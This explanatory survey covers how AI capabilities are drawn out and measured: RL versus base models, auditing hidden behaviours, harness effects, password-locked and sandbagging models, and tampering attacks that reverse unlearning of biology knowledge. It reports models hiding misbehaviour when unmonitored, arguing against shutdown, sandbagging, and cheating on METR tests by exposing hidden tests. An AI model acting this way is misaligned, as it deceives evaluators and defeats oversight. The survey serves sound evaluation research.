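Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments of its own, and they say there is no single way to measure accessible support. The boundary between tail reweighting and barrier-crossing is particularly unclear, because a behaviour can move from one to the other with more computing time. This matters less for evaluators who have already fixed a budget.

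### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers credit reinforcement learning with much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. Usually, a model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Many researchers expected models to discover new ways of reasoning through this training, much as game-playing programs have discovered new strategies in Go.

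Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the original models many more attempts. They used a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so testing it with only one attempt can make it look incapable.

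In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues compared base models, which had only their initial training, with versions also trained with reinforcement learning. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers left worked examples out of the prompt because the base models might have learned from them.

With one attempt, the reinforcement-trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Another trained model began nearly 30% ahead of its base model but eventually fell behind.

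Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems, and after training have a 90% chance on seven and no chance on the other three. Its average score for a single attempt rises from 2% to 63%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves 70%.

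Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers currently practise it, mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. In Li and Liu's terms, this is tail reweighting. By contrast, Yue and colleagues find that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new patterns of reasoning.

A model with hundreds of attempts may get the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The samples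 are small, but they make luck an unlikely explanation for the whole result. The researchers also tested programming, where a program must pass a series of tests and guessing is much less likely to work.

The base models needed only 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. This weakens another objection, that enough attempts will eventually solve anything, since even random typing would produce a correct proof. Yue and colleagues accept that objection in principle.

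It is less clear that a model "can" solve a problem if it fails 99 times out of 100. Harding and Sharadin hold that a capability requires reliable success, which the base model doesn't achieve on its own. It becomes reliable only with many attempts and some way to recognize the right one. Someone looking for a software flaw may be able to test each attempted attack by running it, but a patient asking for a diagnosis usually has no such check. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, even if the base model could already produce every solution occasionally.

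Li and Liu accept in a later paper that reinforcement learning can help to create capabilities, but only as part of a larger process that includes search, tools or interaction with an environment. Yue and colleagues also allow for this possibility, and recommend longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction. Their evidence dates from early 2025 and comes from fairly small open models, so it can't show what much longer training runs do to today's largest systems.

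The formula for *q* also doesn't explain their finding that trained models fail on some problems the base model can solve. If every correct answer earns the same reward and every wrong one earns nothing, then under the formula, training makes correct answers more likely on every problem the base model has any chance of solving. Real training must therefore do something else as well. Perhaps rare solutions never come up during training, or learning to solve one kind of problem changes how the model approaches others.

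### Finding hidden tendencies by restricting training

A model can also hide a tendency. Two versions of Clerk might both be able to flatter customers and both behave well in tests, but one flatters people whenever it detects no monitoring. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell such models apart by how easily they learn the bad behaviour.

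An auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, such as an assistant praising a plainly faulty argument. The auditor then trains the model on them, usually for 100 steps, but updates only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. At regular intervals, a second model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in the model's answers to new prompts.

The auditor repeats the training with different fractions of the model's parameters and divides each score by the score from training all of them. Kane and colleagues call this ratio recovered elicitability. If the model scores 80 out of 100 when all its parameters are trained and 60 when a tenth are, the ratio is 0.75. This adjusts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others even when all the parameters are trained.

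If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour, whether or not it had the tendency before. At fractions in between, a model with the hidden tendency should learn faster. A single score means little by itself, so the auditor needs to compare it with the score of a similar model that lacks the tendency, or with the same model's scores on other behaviours it has no known tendency towards.

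Kane and colleagues began with five pairs of models based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair had been trained to misbehave only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The five behaviours were agreeing with faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, doing only part of a task, arguing against its own shutdown, and recommending quick fixes that do harm later. The other model had been trained on the same kinds of instructions to behave well every time.

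Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the models with hidden behaviours from their partners. In some, the researchers wrote the start of a confession for the model to continue, and in others they asked it to write as someone other than an assistant. Restricted training did distinguish them. When the researchers trained only 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its partner in all five pairs. The difference was greatest at 3–10% for most behaviours, but at 10–50% for leaving tasks unfinished.

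A real auditor is unlikely to have a well-behaved version of the same model for comparison. Kane and colleagues therefore trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five sets of examples, again with 5% of the parameters. Four of the models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour and much less of the other models' behaviours. The fifth, which left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own. The researchers suspect this is because its behaviour involves working through a list, while the others show up in ordinary prose.

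They then tested the method on AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to confess to them. This time the examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. For a model that was sceptical of laws on AI, the examples dismissed companies' internal safety checks and argued for releasing AI quickly. The method separated all seven models tested from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built on. The separation was clearest at 10–20% of the trainable parameters.

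Seven out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Kane and colleagues started with AuditBench's 13 such models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour clearly when prompted in the right way. They set the criteria in advance, which guards against picking the successes afterwards. But the six models they left out include one with a secret loyalty to Russian interests and one that subtly promotes itself. Auditors might especially want to catch behaviours like these, and the experiment provides no evidence that the method would catch them.

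Kane and colleagues also tested tendencies that nobody had put into the models on purpose. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express something like emotional distress after several turns of a difficult conversation. It recovered this behaviour with 15–25% of the trainable parameters, while two comparison models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, did not. In a separate test of Gemma alone, 5% was enough to recover the distress, but the model needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with references to birds. The useful fraction evidently varies between tests, so an auditor has to try several.

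The clearest numbers come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has no way of running. An earlier search through many prompts found some that trigger this behaviour, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the trainable parameters were trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

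This agrees well with the search, but other explanations are possible. The search may have missed prompts that trigger the other two behaviours. Qwen was probably also trained not to recommend drugs, which could slow its learning whether or not it has a hidden tendency to recommend them. The comparison with a well-behaved twin is stronger evidence because both models learn the same behaviour.

Kane and colleagues say they have not tested the method in a realistic audit and don't know how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. An auditor would need access to train the model and would have to guess which behaviours to look for, because the method needs examples of a behaviour to find it. Even a correct result wouldn't show what triggers the behaviour. If the auditor found that Clerk had a hidden tendency to flatter, they would still have to find the prompts that trigger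 it before they could say which customers were likely to see it.

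## Drawing out what a system does not show unprompted

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean any attempt to get a system's best performance on a task, whether or not the system already had the skill. Researchers who contrast elicitation with teaching use the word more narrowly.

Evaluators usually try the easiest changes first. To raise Clerk's score on the difficult fraud tasks, an evaluator might begin by telling it to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). She could then add a few solved cases to the prompt (few-shot prompting), connect Clerk to a calculator and a company register, or build a better scaffold that splits long tasks into parts. She could also let Clerk write 100 answers and pick the best one. Fine-tuning usually comes last because it takes more work and more access.

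### The elicitation loop

An evaluator could keep trying such changes indefinitely, so she needs a way to decide which failures to fix and when to stop. In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a procedure. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set, which she can use as often as she likes, and a test set, which she holds back. She starts with a model that has had at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. Then she runs it on the development tasks, reads the transcripts to see why it failed, fixes what she can, and repeats.

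METR sorts the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have little to do with the model's ability, and one simple fix works for nearly all tasks. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, or an answer submitted unchecked when there was plenty of time to check it.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, for instance, or can't make use of something it read earlier.
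- Tradeoffs are easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of its allowance of tokens, yet telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks.

Refusals count as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Bad habits are harder to classify. Under METR's guidelines, a habit counts as spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise could spot and correct it. Always assuming that a human will finish the job is therefore spurious, while sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how long a plan will take is a real problem.

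The evaluator can stop once she has dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure. She can also stop after dealing with the five most important types, if new ones keep appearing. She then runs the test set, where she may still correct spurious failures but not real ones. A much lower score than on the development set suggests that her fixes worked only on the development tasks.

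METR allows an evaluator to rerun a task after a spurious failure or to count it as a success, and the choice can change the score considerably. Suppose Clerk completes 40 of 100 test tasks, refuses 15, fails 5 because of a software bug, and gets the accounting wrong in the other 40. Counting the 20 spurious failures as successes gives a score of 60%. But Clerk completed only half of the 80 tasks it properly attempted, so if it does equally well when the evaluator reruns the other 20, its score is 50%. METR acknowledges that the procedure may overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious.

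At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team, trying 100 different strategies, would find one. METR suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try to improve the performance. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation using the guidelines when it published them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

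### How much elicitation adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) tries to measure the gains from different post-training enhancements on one scale. It sorts these techniques into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz, so the paper estimates how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement.

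Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power *C* reaches a certain score with the enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need *C′* to reach that score, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C′*/*C*.

In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one most likely to be right. Together, they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much computing power to train, so adding the verifier improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training computing power would have.

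| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions and learns from failed ones | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
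| Solution choice | A verifier picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Same |

The paper cites an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost $50 million. An enhancement that costs 0.1% as much would need about $50,000 of computing power, which many people who could never train such a model themselves could afford.

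The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results. Where no suitable larger model existed for comparison, they assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training. In one case, training with 200 times as much computing power had raised a score by 20 points, and a better verifier raised it by 8. They therefore estimated that the verifier was equivalent to multiplying training computing power by 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same assumption gave a figure of 1.2 million for another mathematics model, and they concede that some of these estimates look implausibly high. An enhancement is also usually narrower than extra training, which tends to improve nearly everything, while a calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic.

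METR (2024) measured how further training and better tooling changed GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks, which included programming, computer administration and web research. In a simple scaffold, a version with only its initial training succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

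METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for such work. The first gap may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to perform. The second may be an underestimate, because METR had limited fine-tuning access and left several obvious techniques untried. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a scaffold can also lower a model's performance.

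Developers also keep finding improvements after a model's first release. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, an open model. Its average score rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, although its developers left most of the initial training unchanged.

### One model, two harnesses

In 2026, a dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games, showed how much of a system's ability a harness can hide. The games are two-dimensional, unfamiliar to the player and come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and the score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with human players.

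OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

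OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. By METR's definitions, spurious failures accounted for most of the 25-point difference. The fix was simple and not specific to these games, and OpenAI already used it in its own products.

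ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses when OpenAI released the model that September. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets the model decide what to write in its notes, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The Provider Adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

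The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the difference in settings doesn't explain the gap. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% on the first harness and 99.9% on the second. Even at "none", it scored 96.7% on the second.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly describes 99.9% as the score of an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The 62.7% score also belongs to an assembled system, Astra together with a harness that throws away most of the model's working. No harness can show the model entirely by itself, because a model needs some software around it to play a game.

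Harding and Sharadin count a model as able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. By that standard, the 99.9% is good evidence about the model, provided the harness doesn't supply the skill. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, draws a similar line in a statement that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. Retained reasoning and compaction are acceptable under this rule.

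With other harnesses, it is harder to tell how much of the result comes from the model. In a third setup, Astra could also write and run programs, and for one maze game it built its own route-finder and a model of how the guards moved. ARC Prize attributes those results to Astra and its tools together. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it. How much of that result to credit to Opus 5 depends on what Nvidia put into the harness.

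The right figure depends on the purpose. The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% to 7.8%, their scores on the benchmark's non-public games with the Standard harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap that reflects both a better model and a better harness. But 99.9% is the right figure for an evaluator who wants to know what customers could do with Astra, since any developer can turn on the same settings. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the Standard harness would have missed more than a third of what Astra could do.

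### Scores that are too high

Evaluators now ask developers for help drawing out a model's capabilities. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its coding harness and access to the model's unedited reasoning. It also supplied a "railfree" version of the model, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards and would therefore refuse less often.

METR still could not get a reliable score, because Sol cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

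| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. A cheating attempt, like a refusal, doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. METR also believes that scaffold prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Telling a model to get the highest score by any means may therefore bring out more cheating along with more skill.

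Elicitation also resembles "benchmaxxing", a term two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use for rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. An evaluator does exactly this with her development tasks. She holds back the test tasks so that she doesn't fool herself, and reports what she tried so that others aren't misled. Developers don't always report enough for readers to check. TNW reports that Reuel and Hardy looked up OpenAI's internal test of false statements in Astra's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing, and found almost no details of the method, not even the number of questions.

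### Testing the methods on locked models

Researchers don't know the best score an ordinary model could reach, so they can't tell how close an elicitation method came to it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoid this problem by using password-locked models. They know how well each model performs with the password, so they can measure how much of that performance a method recovers without it.

The locked models had 7 billion parameters, and without the password they imitated a weaker model, usually one with 1 billion. The researchers locked four kinds of task: programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

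Fine-tuning on good answers worked very well. For tasks with long written answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because the correct choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, whereas a whole program shows the model in detail what kind of answer to give.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from a mediocre model, it outperformed that model but often fell well short of its own performance with the password, however many examples they used. This is a problem for evaluators whose model may already be better than any person or model that could write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for some dangerous capabilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

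An evaluator who has no good examples may still be able to recognise a good answer. The researchers tried this with several forms of reinforcement learning. In one, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors. It did much worse in mathematics, where the model's weak answers were so rarely right that there was little to reward.

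*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the ordinary lock and models with a tougher one based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. The researchers compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden performance of both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the performance of the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the necessary access.

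An evaluator doesn't normally know whether a model is hiding anything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic by not telling the testers which models were hiding something. One team prepared five models. Two, both based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, were sandbagging, meaning they hid their ability in tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

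The second team spent 160 hours working with prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified one model out of five correctly. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer, expecting honest models to gain less from one example than from many. Kane and colleagues restricted the number of trained parameters for much the same reason. The fine-tuning exposed one of the two sandbagging models, Cedar, whose scores rose even higher than they had with the password. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

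The second sandbagging model, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of computer-security puzzles, and the team ran out of time before it could train the models on them. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training had done more than restore the hidden ability. One model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on a science test after training on a single answer. Fine-tuning on examples of the test task was a good way to draw out these models' full performance, but a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

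Training on other tasks did not unlock Oak. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one subject could unlock others, even if each subject had a different password, but the subject of those examples was itself locked. When they used examples from a subject they had never locked, fine-tuning was much less effective, which fits the Oak result. An evaluator worried about one dangerous task therefore can't rely on examples from safer tasks.

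### Artificial locks and natural ones

Results on locked models are useful only if real hidden capabilities behave similarly, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A password lock follows one simple rule, but Greenblatt and colleagues note that a real model's performance may depend on its context in much more complicated ways. They also deliberately trained the strong behaviour into their models, which may have made it easier to bring back. The models' weak answers imitated strong ones, so reinforcement learning had something to build on that a naturally occurring case might lack.

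One experiment tested whether a hidden skill is easier to unlock when the lock was added by fine-tuning. It used very small models that applied a series of simple functions to digits. Some learned the skill first and were locked later, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, although the total was still small. Fine-tuning evidently adds a fairly shallow lock, and a deeper one might take more work to remove than most of these experiments suggest.

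Some natural cases probably resemble the artificial ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous skill with training that only suppresses it. As in a password-locked model, fine-tuning would have hidden the skill, and training on a few good examples might bring it back. A model that underperformed for reasons of its own might be easier to catch than a password-locked model if it reasoned openly about its strategy, but harder to unlock if it adapted to the evaluator's methods.

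Locked models do not help evaluators find the kind of failure that affected ARC-AGI-3. The obstacle there was in the harness, so a locked model would have scored poorly even with its password. An evaluator who matched that score would have wrongly concluded that her methods had recovered all of the model's capability.

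## Modifying the weights to estimate the worst case

Fine-tuning was the most reliable way to unlock the password-locked models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, perhaps with more time and better data than the evaluators had. Its developer therefore needs to know what other people could make the model do, and the most direct way to find out is to fine-tune it before they do.

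### The released version is only a starting point

Developers have often estimated the risk of an open release by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version. A 99% refusal rate doesn't show that the release is safe if further training can bring that rate close to zero.

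*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Anyone who runs an open model can also switch off its filters, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

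Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless and widely used. They expect deliberate misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But once a group has modified a model, it can share the result, and others need only download it. An evaluator should therefore base the modification budget on the best-equipped person or group that might share a modified model. That budget could be far larger than a typical user's.

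Changing the weights can also help testers assess closed models. Someone may steal the weights, and some providers let customers fine-tune a copy. Even if users can only send prompts, testers can't try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more possible prompts of just 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Che and colleagues propose stress-testing a model by changing its weights or internal activity, which they call tampering, much as engineers design buildings to withstand loads several times greater than they expect.

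### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

Che and colleagues tried this on models trained with "unlearning", which is meant to remove particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, intended to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method at regular intervals during training and added one model published by another team, for a total of 65.

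The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, to measure what knowledge remained in the models. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological threats. Each has four answer choices, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25. The original Llama model scored 0.70.

The researchers then tried 11 methods of bringing the knowledge back. Five changed only the input, for example by searching for a string of text that would improve the model's answers. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two altered its internal activity while it ran, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. Two of the fine-tuning methods used biology papers, and the third used general text.

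For each method, the table shows the version that best combined forgetting biology with keeping other abilities. The last column rates the quality of the model's longer answers from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | After the best input attack | After the strongest tampering | Quality of longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
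| Gradient Difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Representation Noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
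| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Accuracy fell to between 0.24 and 0.32 after unlearning, so an evaluator using an ordinary test would conclude that the unlearning had worked. Input attacks recovered at most 14 percentage points, while tampering recovered more than 30 for every method except Tamper Attack Resistance. The model produced by that method could barely write fluent text, so it would be of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

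Che and colleagues rank the methods with an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing).

General ability is a weighted average of three other tests, with half the weight on the quality of longer answers. Representation Rerouting reduced biology accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by only 0.01, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance reduced them by 0.42 and 0.38, for a score of 0.09. A perfect method would score 1. Representation Rerouting scored highest, but tampering raised the model's biology accuracy back to 0.66. A developer who chose a method by this score alone would not know how easily someone could reverse it.

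Reversing the unlearning took very little training. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps (updates to the weights) and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The model could hardly have learned so much biology from so few examples, so unlearning had probably left most of the knowledge in the weights.

### Using tampering to predict what prompts can do

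Most users of a closed model can't tamper with it, so its provider mainly wants to know whether tampering predicts what someone could achieve with a new kind of prompt. Che and colleagues couldn't test attacks that hadn't been invented yet, so they substituted their five input attacks, which they hadn't used in training the models.

For 64 of the 65 models, the better result from the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers was at least as high as the result of the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own attack, which it kept secret from the researchers who had prepared the models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack for 60 of the 65. An evaluator who treated the fine-tuned score as the most that prompts could achieve would have been wrong about one model in the first comparison and five in the second.

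The method may be less dependable than these figures suggest. All 65 models come from the same Llama model, and 64 of them are snapshots from just eight unlearning methods. The original Llama model was also an exception, because the best input attack raised its accuracy to 0.75 and the strongest tampering raised it only to 0.71. That model had no suppressed knowledge to recover, so fine-tuning may give a cautious estimate only when earlier training has suppressed some knowledge.

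Fine-tuning can also greatly overstate what users can do. The Representation Rerouting model reached 0.28 with the best input attack and 0.66 with tampering. A provider that kept this model's weights secure but assumed that users could match the tampered model might withhold a product that was safe in practice. The tampering result is still a useful warning, because much of the knowledge remains in the model and a better prompt could elicit it.

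Another question is how many attacks an evaluator needs to run. Each of the 65 models has 11 results, the improvement under each attack. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for a few combined scales that reproduce most of the differences between models. Three scales, or components, accounted for 89% of the variation. If the 11 results had been unrelated and had varied equally, three components would have accounted for only 3/11, or 27%.

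Many of the attacks therefore seem to exploit related weaknesses, and an evaluator can learn a lot from a few well-chosen ones. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering results also raised the correlation between predicted and actual results for the worst input attack from 0.77 to 0.83. But the 89% figure describes the models as a group. An attack that works on only one model adds little to the total variation, but it may be the one that matters most to that model's developer.

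### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the test was meant to determine whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, a level defined in OpenAI's safety policy, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

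The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, data on the harmful subject, and perhaps several million dollars for computing time. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That assumption must rest largely on expertise and data, because the attacker might be able to afford the final training run, though not all the experiments and staff behind it. OpenAI puts that run at 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $6.3 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

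The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero with little effect on its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training covered using a web browser and included specialist material, some of which would be hard for a novice to assemble. The cybersecurity training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

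They compared the biology model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse, and with three open models from other developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
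| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

As released, gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. It still scored below the experts' consensus score of 54% on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that task.

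Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it remained below o3's. In a harder test that required a series of steps to attack a simulated network, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues give some reasons for the difference. The original gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped little, and the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases. Most of the model's failures were general, such as wasting time or giving up on a good approach too early. It had already been trained extensively in that kind of work.

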